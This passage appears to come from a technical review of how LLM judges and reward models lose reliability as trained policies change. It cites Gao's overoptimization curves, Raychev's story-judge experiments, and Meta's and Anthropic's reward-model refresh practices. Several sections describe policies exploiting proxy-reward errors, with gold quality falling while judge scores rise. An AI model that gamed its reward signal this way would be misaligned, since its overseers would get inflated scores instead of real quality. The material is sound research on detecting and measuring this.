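| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% |
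| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% |

JudgeLM beat PandaLM by 16 points on JudgeLM's test set but was slightly behind on PandaLM's, so the gap between them shifted by about 17 points. This shift is far larger than any in the study by Singh and colleagues, but the two judges differ in much more than whose answers they were trained on. JudgeLM learned from GPT-4's verdicts on answers from 11 models, and PandaLM from GPT-3.5's verdicts on answers from five. Their base models, prompts and questions also differ, and GPT-4 labeled JudgeLM's test set while people labeled PandaLM's. A judge is also not always the best of the three on its own test set, since Auto-J, which is larger, beat PandaLM on PandaLM's.

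The task format alone can have a large effect on a judge's score. Huang and colleagues tested Prometheus, a judge trained to grade one answer at a time, on the JudgeLM test. It scored 24.6% when choosing between two answers, and 54.2% when it graded each answer separately and the grades were compared. The answers were the same in both cases, so a judge's low score on an unfamiliar test set may result only from difficulty following the instructions.

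All four released judges also did poorly on the four adversarial sets of LLMBar, a benchmark in which the wrong answer often looks more polished. They picked the right answer 17% to 47% of the time, compared with 64% to 77% for GPT-4. Huang and colleagues suspect that the judges' high scores on their own test sets depend partly on superficial cues. But the researchers didn't test the base models before judge training, so the judges may not have learned to rely on those cues from the training answers.

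A further experiment gives better evidence that a judge's training data shapes its verdicts. Huang and colleagues trained three new judges on JudgeLM's data. One generated its verdicts as text, one used the same base model with a classification layer, and one used DeBERTa, a different kind of network about a twentieth of the size. All three scored 81% to 82% on the JudgeLM test, close to GPT-4's 84%. But their verdicts agreed much more closely with one another (F1 scores of 83 to 85) than with GPT-4's (64 to 65). Correct verdicts alone can't explain this, because GPT-4 was about as accurate. The three judges must also have made many of the same mistakes, and all three had the same training data.

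## Measurements during training: how a judge performs as the policy moves away from its data

None of the new models in the generator-swap experiments had trained on the judge's scores, so any answers that it misjudged came up by chance. During reinforcement learning, the target policy starts as the source policy, or a close variant of it, and changes in whatever direction raises its scores. Training therefore makes the answers that the judge overrates more common.

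This selection can lower a judge's measured accuracy during training even if the judge never relied on its source policy's habits. Researchers need to know how much selection lowers accuracy by itself before they attribute a drop to specialization.

### Selection without specialization

Suppose a judge's score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the expected quality of an answer with score $\hat x$ is then

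$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat X=\hat x]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(\hat x-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If $X$ and $Z$ have equal variance, an answer that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point better than average, and the other point is noise. This is a mild form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

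Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, connect the fraction in this formula to pairwise accuracy. They write the relation as an integral and solve it numerically, but it also has a simple closed form. If the judge's accuracy on random pairs is $a$, the share of a score gain that reflects real quality is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}=\cos^2\big(\pi(1-a)\big).$$

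When a judge is 90% accurate, about 90% of the gain in its scores reflects a real gain in quality. At 75% accuracy, half of it does, and at 60%, only a tenth does. A widening gap between scores and quality therefore doesn't show that a judge has become less accurate.

In this model, though, quality always rises with the score, only more slowly. If quality falls while the score keeps rising, one of the model's assumptions about the errors must be false. For instance, the errors may grow larger on the answers that training favors.

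### Gold and proxy curves

Gao and colleagues found such a fall using their gold-model setup. They optimized GPT-3 policies, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy reward model in two ways. One was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers from the policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, leaving the policy unchanged. The other was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

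They measured how far each method had moved the answers by $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$, which is about 6 at $n=1{,}000$ and 10 at $n=60{,}000$. The average gold score, set to zero for the initial policy, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d).$$

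The coefficient $\alpha$ controls the early improvement and $\beta$ the later decline. The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the distance at which best-of-$n$ peaks and the gold score at that peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it still fit when they tested it up to $n=60{,}000$.

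| What they varied | What happened |
|---|---|
| Size of the proxy (3 million to 3 billion parameters) | Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ stayed about the same |
| Number of comparisons | Proxies barely beat chance below about 2,000 comparisons, and more data then raised gold scores |
| Size of the policy (1.2 or 6 billion) | The larger policy improved less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance |
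| KL penalty | The gold score at a given distance didn't improve, so the penalty acted like stopping early |
| Optimization method | Reinforcement learning moved much further than best-of-$n$ for a similar effect |

The result for the KL penalty fits the theory of Song and colleagues, whose guarantee depends on how far the policy ends up from the reference, regardless of how it got there. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to their training settings.

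They attribute most of the decline to answers outside the proxy's training distribution, where a cue such as length no longer correlates with quality. Ackermann and colleagues similarly interpret overoptimization as covariate shift under misspecification. But the gold score also declined under best-of-$n$, where the policy that supplied the proxy's training pairs wrote every answer. Selecting answers that the source policy rarely writes, and that the proxy seldom saw in training, is enough to cause the decline even without a new style.

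The curves also can't show how much of the decline under PPO comes from specialization. They track average gold scores, not the proxy's accuracy on pairs from each stage, and no second proxy was trained on the later policy's answers. The gold model may also have lost accuracy on those answers.

Gao and colleagues did use the formula to estimate what refreshing would be worth. Suppose a developer divides a distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and trains a new proxy at the start of each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

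$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log\frac{d}{k}\Big)=R_{\text{RL}}(d)+\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\log k.$$

Four stages would add $1.39\,\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d$, and sixteen would add only twice as much. Refreshing would help most where $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ is large, which in these experiments is where the proxies are small. These estimates extrapolate from single-stage runs, and Gao and colleagues didn't test them. The $\alpha$ term doesn't depend on $k$, so refreshing would not reduce the loss from ordinary noise.

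### Judges trained on human stories

The proxies in those experiments at least started with the policy's own answers. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges on stories written by many Reddit users, then used the judges to train language models. Every story the judges scored during that second stage came from a language model, a kind of writer they had not learned from.

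The data came from LitBench, a set of pairs of stories written for the same prompt, in which the story with more votes counts as better. Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 of these pairs to serve as the gold judge, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to relabel about 22,000 pairs of human stories and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on the relabeled pairs.

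Some of these judges answered only "A" or "B" and learned by supervised fine-tuning. Others, the thinking judges, wrote out their reasoning first and learned by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The thinking judges were more accurate on held-out human stories at every size.

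Raychev and colleagues then used each judge to train a policy by online DPO. The policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the training step made the preferred story more likely. If the two verdicts canceled out, they dropped the pair. They saved stories every ten steps, had the gold judge compare them, and converted the results into Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

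The table shows the answer-only judge's lead over the thinking judge, measured first by the highest rating each policy reached and then by the average of its five highest ratings.

| Policy | Judge | Lead in peak rating (95% interval) | Lead in top-five average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | −19 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 (43 to 176) | +94 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 (−32 to 104) | +24 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 (104 to 239) | +159 |
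| 4B | 4B | +135 (49 to 241) | +141 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 (−67 to 143) | +25 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 (128 to 488) | +193 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 (158 to 573) | +243 |

The less accurate judge produced the higher peak in seven of eight settings, and in five of those the interval for the difference excludes zero. The average lead of 126 points means the gold judge would choose the answer-only policy's story about two-thirds of the time. The intervals come from resampling the stored comparisons, so they don't include variation between training runs.

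A separate set of ratings compares trained judges with the same models before judge training, using 4B models as both judge and policy. Ratings peaked at 961 for the trained answer-only judge and 803 for the trained thinking judge, compared with 476 and 542 for the untrained versions. Training judges on human stories therefore still helped when they judged a language model's stories, much as training on weak models' solutions helped with strong models' solutions in the study by Singh and colleagues.

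But the trained thinking judge's advantage didn't last. Between steps 320 and 460, its policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501, while the judge's own rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972. Independent noise can't produce that pattern. Gold ratings do fluctuate, and the untrained thinking judge's policy rose from 414 to 542 in the last ten of those steps, but a fall of 300 points is much larger than that. Across the eight matched settings, policies trained by thinking judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained by answer-only judges.

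Another comparison used two checkpoints of the same thinking judge. Accuracy on human stories was 79.2% at step 250 and 82.3% at step 300, yet training with the earlier checkpoint produced the better policy. This is consistent with the last few points of accuracy having come from fitting peculiarities of the human pairs, but it is a single comparison, and chance differences between runs could also explain it.

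#### Did the thinking judges become less accurate?

Raychev and colleagues have no reliable measurement of either kind of judge's accuracy on the policy's stories. Without it, the reversal might not involve any loss of accuracy. Two judges with the same error rate can train different policies because some errors matter more than others. If $\Delta$ is the policy's preference for the better story in a pair, relative to the reference model, then a wrong verdict changes the DPO gradient by

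$$\nabla_\theta\ell_{\text{wrong}}-\nabla_\theta\ell_{\text{right}}=\beta\,\nabla_\theta\Delta.$$

The size and direction of this change depend on the pair. A few mistakes on pairs whose gradients are large and point the same way could do more damage than many scattered mistakes.

The judges in this comparison also differ in both how they were trained and whether they reason. An answer-only judge trained by GRPO, or a thinking judge trained on written reasoning, would help separate the two effects. Raychev and colleagues did train a 4B thinking judge on a larger model's reasoning, but it reached only 64.7% accuracy on the fixed pairs, compared with 83.2% for GRPO.

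The gold judge is a more serious problem. It is also an answer-only Qwen3 model trained by supervised fine-tuning on human stories, so it differs from the answer-only judges only in size and may share their mistakes. With a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak began with the same line. The gold judge cannot penalize this repetition across stories because it compares only two stories at a time, both for the same prompt.

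Raychev and colleagues also had a different judge, Qwen3-235B, compare stories from the policies' peaks. It chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons (17 of 40 with 4B judges and 25 of 40 with 14B judges), which is close to even. This small test doesn't rule out a real advantage for that policy, but most of the evidence for one depends on the gold judge.

Moving further from the starting point sometimes helped. In experiments with an answer-only judge, Raychev and colleagues lowered $\beta$, the DPO setting that keeps the policy near its reference model, from 0.1 to 0.002, and the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. By the gold judge's ratings, the answer-only judge's preferences were still useful over this range on stories less like those the policy had originally written.

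Policy size mattered more than it had for Gao and colleagues. With a 4B thinking judge, the 4B policy peaked around step 320 and the 8B policy around step 130. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner. But a larger policy might also move further from its starting point in each step, and Gao and colleagues compared their policies at equal distances from that point, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

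### A judge that stayed calibrated on mathematics

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* uses checkable answers instead of a gold model. The researchers used a judge with about 27 billion parameters to train a much smaller policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on competition mathematics. The judge receives a problem and a solution, but not the reference answer, and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. The researchers also recorded whether each of the policy's 25,600 training solutions was correct.

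They adjusted the judge's raw probability $p$ using two fitted numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$r=\sigma\big(a\,\mathrm{logit}(p)+b\big),\qquad \mathrm{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The calibration came from 1,024 solutions by four other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and stayed fixed throughout training. It therefore had to remain accurate on solutions from a different model, the policy, as that policy changed.

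Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how well it survived. The researchers sorted the $N$ solutions into ten bins by predicted probability and compared the average prediction in each bin with the share of solutions that were correct:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{share correct}_b-\text{average prediction}_b\big|.$$

Another run of the same experiment used a softmax judge. This judge uses the same 27B model and calibration solutions but reads the probabilities that the model assigns to the option letters.

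| On the policy's own solutions | Decision judge | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Chance of scoring a correct solution above an incorrect one (AUROC) | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average reward minus actual accuracy, over training | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Policy's accuracy on the MATH500 test afterward | 76.8% | 75.5% |

The policy started at 72.2% on MATH500, and training directly on the reference answers raised its score to 76.9%. The difference between the two judges' policies is within the margin of error. In 57% of the groups of eight solutions that GRPO compared, all eight were right or all eight were wrong, so better ranking had no effect on most updates.

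The gap between reward and accuracy stayed nearly flat for the decision judge. If the policy had been learning to fool the judge, average reward would have risen faster than accuracy. The policy's solutions grew from an average of 837 tokens to 1,056, probably because longer solutions helped it get more problems right, not because it was exploiting a length bias. The policy trained on the reference answers reached a similar length, 1,049 tokens.

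#### How much do verifiable answers explain?

A final answer in mathematics is right or wrong however the policy phrases it, and a 27B judge can often solve the problem itself, so a 1.7B policy can't easily raise its reward through style alone. A judge of short stories has no correct answer to check against. Training also lasted only 100 steps, and a longer run might have revealed weaknesses in the judge that this one didn't.

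A judge can be unreliable even on tasks with checkable answers if it can't do the checking itself. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* also tested the judge on other models' answers in several subjects. When its uncalibrated probability was above 0.9, its verdict was correct for 87% of mathematics solutions but only 74% of computer programs. Unit tests can show whether a program works, but the judge had to decide without running it.

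The source data also could do little to specialize this judge. Its developers trained it for general decision-making, not on preference data, and only $a$ and $b$ came from the other models' solutions. A reward model whose weights all come from fitting one policy's answers could learn much more of that policy's style. The flat gap is evidence that a strong judge can remain reliable as a policy changes, but it is weak evidence about whether a specialized judge would.

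The decision judge and the softmax judge assessed solutions to the same problems, so the decision judge must have done better because of how it was trained or how it produces its probabilities, not because the answers were verifiable. FuturixAI, which built the decision judge, ran the study, with one run for each reward.

When the researchers trained the policy only on problems it usually failed, the judge became overconfident. Its average probability of correctness was 0.28, but only 17% of the solutions were correct. Some of this overconfidence would occur even if the judge scored correct and incorrect solutions exactly as before, because the share of correct solutions was lower than the roughly 36% in the calibration data (odds of 0.20 instead of 0.56). By Bayes' rule, a score that corresponds to a 50% chance of correctness among the calibration solutions corresponds to only a 27% chance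 among solutions to the hard problems.

This is a change in how often the policy succeeds, not necessarily in its style. It would also explain why the judge was slightly underconfident on the full set of problems, where the policy probably succeeded more than 36% of the time. However, the change in success rate can't explain everything, because the judge also ranked hard solutions less accurately, with AUROC falling to 0.89. Changing only the proportion of correct solutions would leave AUROC the same.

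### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, before any training. Wen and colleagues tested how well this works. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B after flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each model took a turn as the gold model while the other nine served as proxies, giving 90 combinations. For each combination, they compared the policy $\pi$ trained with the proxy to the policy $\pi^*$ trained directly with the gold model:

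$$\frac{J_{r^*}(\pi)-J_{r^*}(\pi_0)}{J_{r^*}(\pi^*)-J_{r^*}(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J_{r^*}$ is the average gold score and $\pi_0$ is the initial policy. The ratio is 1 if the proxy works as well as the gold model and 0 if the policy doesn't improve.

The Spearman correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ and 0.61 for PPO. (Spearman correlation compares rankings, and 1 means they match exactly.) Proxies of similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. With some gold models, the gold score hardly fell as optimization continued, while with others it fell for nearly every proxy, which a simple noise model can't explain.

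Reinforcement learning applies a reward model to the policy's own answers, so accuracy on those answers might be expected to predict better. Wen and colleagues tested this by building test sets from individual models' answers. They later optimized Llama 3 8B.

| Who wrote the test answers | Correlation, best-of-$n$ | Correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
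| Qwen2 7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Several models (original RewardBench) | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Llama's own answers gave the highest correlation for PPO and the lowest for best-of-$n$. Most of the differences are small compared with the reported uncertainty of about 0.04 in each value, so Wen and colleagues conclude that on-policy test answers may not be necessary.

This experiment isn't well suited to detecting specialization, though, because the ten reward models differ in how many of their labels were wrong, not in whose answers they learned from. A reward model damaged by random labels will probably be worse on every model's answers, and almost any test set can show that. On-policy test answers would matter more when choosing between a reward model trained on the policy's answers and one trained on another model's.

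*RewardBench 2* (2025), a reward model benchmark, also used reward models to train policies. It separates reward models that share the policy's lineage and were trained on similar prompts from those with a different lineage or different training prompts. The second group scored well on the benchmark and in best-of-$n$ sampling but lagged behind in PPO.

This suggests that a benchmark can miss a mismatch between reward model and policy, and that the mismatch matters more when training changes the policy. But the second group combines two kinds of mismatch, so unfamiliar prompts might explain the result. A reward model can also start from the same base model as the policy and still learn from comparisons of other models' answers, so a shared lineage doesn't guarantee a shared source policy.

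Within the first group, benchmark scores were a poor guide to which reward model would work best. Four of these reward models scored between 60.0 and 68.7 on the benchmark, but the policies trained on them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.4 on later tests. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were correlated with worse results after RLHF. The positive correlations that Wen and colleagues found may partly reflect the wide range of quality they created by flipping labels, since a benchmark can separate bad reward models from good ones without ranking the good ones correctly.

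### Errors that matter for one policy and not another

A reward model's usefulness can depend on the policy even when its accuracy doesn't. Razin and colleagues proved that a policy learns slowly from a reward model that gives its likely answers nearly equal scores, even if the reward model ranks those answers perfectly. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) found that some of a reward model's individual mistakes are harmless and others speed up training.

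Their theory considers one prompt and a simplified policy that gives each answer $y$ a number $z(y)$, called a logit. A higher logit makes an answer more likely. In the simplest case, where answers share no features, training on exact gradients changes the logit at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}z_t(y)=\pi_t(y)\big(r(y)-V_t\big),$$

where $V_t$ is the policy's average reward at time $t$. An answer gains probability fastest when it is already common and scores well above average.

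Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.82. The mediocre answer's logit grows 89 times as fast as the best answer's, because the mediocre answer is a hundred times as common and its reward is nearly as far above average. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time and may take a very long time to switch to the best one.

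A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1 helps training by removing this trap. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved grows without limit as the best answer's initial probability $p$ shrinks. They show that escaping the mediocre answer takes time at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$, while training with the mistaken reward takes at most on the order of $1/p$. Ignoring constants, these bounds differ only by a factor of about three when $p$ is one in a million, so the guaranteed speedup is modest unless the best answer is extremely rare.

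The same mistake does not help a policy that already gives the best answer more often than the mediocre one. Two policies can therefore get different results from identical scores, even when both have familiar styles. When a new policy improves less than an old one did under the same reward model, this is another explanation to rule out before concluding that the reward model has specialized.

Mistakes about very unlikely answers usually have little effect at first. Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of answers that the reward model scores wrongly, with errors no larger than $\Delta$, and let $B$ be the largest length of an answer's feature vector. Shang and colleagues prove that training on the wrong scores stays within a distance $\varepsilon$ of training on the right ones up to time $T$ if

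$$\pi_0(\mathcal{Z})\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}}.$$

The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of answers. With $B=\Delta=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the wrongly scored answers can have a total probability of about one in a million if $T=1$, but only about four in a hundred billion if $T=2$. The protection weakens quickly as training continues, so a rare error that is negligible early on can still dominate later.

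To use these ideas in choosing a reward model, Shang and colleagues changed the definition of pairwise accuracy. Their version forgives a reward model for ranking the rejected answer $y_l$ above the preferred answer $y_w$ if $y_l$ still scores below the policy's average, since such an answer is unlikely to gain probability. A pair counts as correct if

$$r(x,y_l)<\max\big\{r(x,y_w),\,\bar V(x)\big\},$$

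where $\bar V(x)$ is an estimate of the policy's average reward for the prompt. The same reward model can therefore have a different accuracy for each policy, even on a fixed set of pairs.

They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the gold standard. The revised accuracy usually predicted the improvement in gold score better than ordinary accuracy did. But the correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative, so choosing a reward model by even the revised accuracy would often mean choosing the wrong one.

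Shang and colleagues also gave more weight to pairs that the policy was likely to write, but this didn't consistently help. Wen and colleagues had a similar result when they used the policy's own answers as the test set. Both teams used the policy as it was before training, so their results don't show whether accuracy on the answers it writes later would be a better guide.

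## Developers' reports: why laboratories collect new comparisons for each model version

By 2022, developers were retraining reward models on new outputs, and their reports explain why. Some of these projects used more than a million human comparisons. But the developers were building products, and their data changed in several ways at once, so the reports are better evidence of what experienced teams do than of how much accuracy an old reward model loses.

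### Meta's 14 batches of comparisons

Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for *Llama 2* in 14 weekly batches. The batches grew as Meta added annotators and the annotators became more efficient, and the last batch was larger than the first six combined.

| Batch | Comparisons | Share of all comparisons | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 0.4% | 159 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 3.5% | 163 |
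| 10 | 136,729 | 9.6% | 230 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 17.6% | 259 |

Answers became about 60% longer, so a reward model trained only on the first batch would later have had to score answers much longer than most of those it had learned from. Meta also asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones. As the chatbot improved, annotators more often had to choose between two equally good answers, and the share of pairs they rated "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply.

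A shift toward close pairs would by itself lower measured accuracy, because Meta's helpfulness model did much worse on them. Its accuracy across the four ratings, from clearest to least clear, was 80.7%, 67.5%, 60.9% and 54.7%. If all four were equally common, its overall accuracy would be 66.0%. If their shares were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, in the same order, it would be 61.7%.

Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing and plotted reward models' accuracy as the training data grew. Accuracy generally rose and hadn't leveled off by the end. But each later reward model had more comparisons as well as newer ones, and more comparisons help by themselves. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fitted a formula to the accuracy of Anthropic's reward models on helpfulness comparisons:

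$$\text{Accuracy}\approx 0.72+0.007\,\log\frac{P}{10^{11}}+0.015\,\log\frac{D}{8\cdot 10^{4}},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, sixteen times as much data adds about four percentage points. Meta's data grew by that factor between the fourth batch and the last. The formula comes from other models and annotators, so it is only a rough guide, but four points is also about what Singh and colleagues gained by refreshing judges in their controlled experiment.

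Testing a reward model trained on early comparisons against one trained on the same number of late comparisons would isolate the value of newer answers. *Llama 2* supports its warning about hyper-specialization with a citation, not with a test of this kind.

Meta compared its reward models with other developers'. Its helpfulness model scored 63.2% on Meta's own helpfulness pairs and 72.0% on Anthropic's, while a reward model from the Open Assistant project scored 53.8% and 67.7%. Both models scored lower on Meta's pairs, which suggests those pairs were harder. But Meta's model led by 9.4 points on Meta's pairs and by 4.3 on Anthropic's. Some of that difference may arise because Meta's model was fitted to Llama 2's answers, though the two reward models also differ in size and training data.

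Meta trained its final helpfulness reward model on new comparisons and on open-source datasets of other models' answers and human writing. It kept the open-source data because the data did no measurable harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit. Meta also scored its chatbot with a more general reward model trained on diverse open-source data, and the two reward models' scores hadn't diverged. *Llama 2* suggests that the regular updates may have helped, but this is untested because no training run skipped them.

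### The research behind "hyper-specialization"

*Llama 2* cites earlier work by Thomas Scialom, one of its two corresponding authors. In *ColdGANs*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) trained text generators as generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a discriminator learns to tell the generator's text from human writing, and the generator learns to produce text that the discriminator mistakes for human writing.

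They tested whether a discriminator still worked when they changed the generator's sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. If $z_i$ is the generator's raw score for token $i$, its probability of choosing that token at temperature $T$ is

$$q_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

As $T$ approaches 0, the generator always chooses the highest-scoring token. At $T=1$ it uses its normal probabilities, and as $T$ approaches infinity every token becomes equally likely. The researchers trained a separate discriminator on summaries sampled at each of these temperatures, and a fourth on all three kinds. The table shows the average probability each discriminator gave to a text being human-written. An ideal discriminator would give 1 to human-written summaries and 0 to everything else.

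| Discriminator trained on | Human | $T=0$ | $T=1$ | $T=\infty$ | Earlier generator, $T=0$ | Earlier generator, $T=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T=0$ | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| $T=1$ | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| $T=\infty$ | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The discriminator trained at $T=0$ gave random strings of tokens a 92% chance of being human-written, higher than the 79% it gave real human summaries. The discriminator trained on random strings gave them only 8%, so they aren't hard to recognize. The first discriminator's failure must therefore come from what it had learned, and Scialom and colleagues describe this failure as "extreme specialization".

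Changing the generator's version had a much smaller effect. The last two columns use the generator from one pass through the training data earlier. At matching temperatures, the discriminators' estimates rose only from 0.17 to 0.26 and from 0.23 to 0.31. The work that *Llama 2* cites therefore found severe specialization to a sampling method but only mild specialization to a model version, which is what changes between rounds of RLHF. The test also used a newer discriminator to judge an older generator, the reverse of Meta's problem.

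Training also favors specialization more in discriminators than in reward models. A discriminator is trained to recognize a machine's writing, so it can use any recurring feature of the generator's output. When a reward model compares answers from one policy, only the features that vary with quality are useful.

Training the discriminator on text from all three temperatures removed the worst failures, but it then assigned a lower probability to human summaries being human. To keep discriminators accurate on earlier versions of the generator, Scialom and colleagues replaced 1% of the discriminators' training examples with text from the generator's recent training steps.

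A second paper describes a loop more like RLHF. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020), in *Discriminative Adversarial Search for Abstractive Summarization*, used a discriminator to guide a summarizer without changing the summarizer's weights. The search builds several candidate summaries one token at a time and keeps the candidates with the highest scores:

$$S(\hat y)=\log P(\hat y\mid x)+\alpha\,\log D(x,\hat y).$$

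Here $P(\hat y\mid x)$ is the summarizer's probability of writing the partial summary $\hat y$ for article $x$, $D(x,\hat y)$ is the discriminator's probability that a person wrote it, and $\alpha$ sets the discriminator's influence.

The discriminator first learns to distinguish human summaries from the summarizer's ordinary ones. Once it guides the search, the search avoids mistakes the discriminator can detect, so the mistakes that remain are more likely to be ones it misses. The researchers therefore retrained it to distinguish human summaries from the ones it had guided, used the retrained version to guide another set, and repeated this until the results stopped changing.

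| On news articles | No discriminator | Original discriminator | Retrained discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra length compared with human summaries (tokens) | 45.6 | 29.8 | 16.8 |
| Word overlap with human summaries (ROUGE-1) | 42.98 | 42.90 | 44.05 |

These figures measure the summaries, not the discriminator. Scialom and colleagues assume that the original discriminator failed on the summaries it had guided, but they don't report its accuracy on them. The better summaries after retraining are consistent with that assumption, but the retrained discriminator had also had more training, which could explain the improvement.

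Retraining required no human labeling in this setting, because the researchers always knew whether a person or the summarizer had written a text. Training a reward model requires someone to decide which of two new answers is better, so Meta had to pay for new human judgments.

### Anthropic's weekly updates

Anthropic used a similar schedule a year before *Llama 2* appeared. Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness comparisons from three sources: an assistant that hadn't yet gone through RLHF, best-of-$n$ sampling with an early reward model (most often with $n=16$), and a series of RLHF policies that they updated about once a week for five weeks. In each round they added new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models, and used these to train new policies.

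| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Initial assistant | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best of several answers | 52,000 | 70% |
| RLHF policies | 22,000 | 67% |

The final reward model was trained on comparisons from all three sources, so the seven-point drop in accuracy didn't occur because the newer answers were missing from its training data. The model was less accurate on the second source than on the first, even though the second supplied the most comparisons. Bai and colleagues conclude that better answers are harder to tell apart. The third source's smaller size may also have contributed. An older reward model that lost seven points on the newest answers would have done no worse than this newly trained one.

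The developers' main reason for the updates was that reward models became less reliable at high scores. On pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as the threshold rose. The developers give three causes: good answers may need more skill to compare, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring answers usually have similar scores.

Even a perfectly calibrated reward model is less accurate when two answers are close in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it is right only 62% of the time when their scores differ by half a point. New comparisons can fill a gap in the training data, but such pairs would remain hard to rank.

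In a controlled experiment, Bai and colleagues also trained one reward model on 44,000 comparisons of the initial assistant's answers and another on 44,000 comparisons split evenly among the three sources. They then trained a policy with each reward model, using the same settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed-source reward model, so having more labels can't explain the benefit.

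This is closer to a stale-judge control than anything in Meta's report, but it measures the policies rather than the reward models' accuracy. The training prompts also differed, because each run drew them partly from its own set of comparisons. The annotators changed during the project too, and Bai and colleagues think annotator quality probably improved, which would make the newer labels more useful whichever policy wrote the answers.

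In another experiment, they split their earlier data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against the first. The two reward models agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first gave the policy higher scores than the second. This gap more likely comes from the policy exploiting errors peculiar to the first reward model than from specialization to the source policies, since both reward models learned from the same policies' answers. Any errors that the two shared, including a reliance on the source policies' style, wouldn't show up in the gap.

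Some evidence also suggested that the reward models worked on policies unlike those that produced their training data. Nearly all the answers in that data came from models with 52 billion parameters, yet Bai and colleagues successfully used the reward models to train policies more than fifty times smaller. Some of the smaller policies were unstable in training, which Bai and colleagues attribute to the difference between those policies' answers and the reward models' training data.

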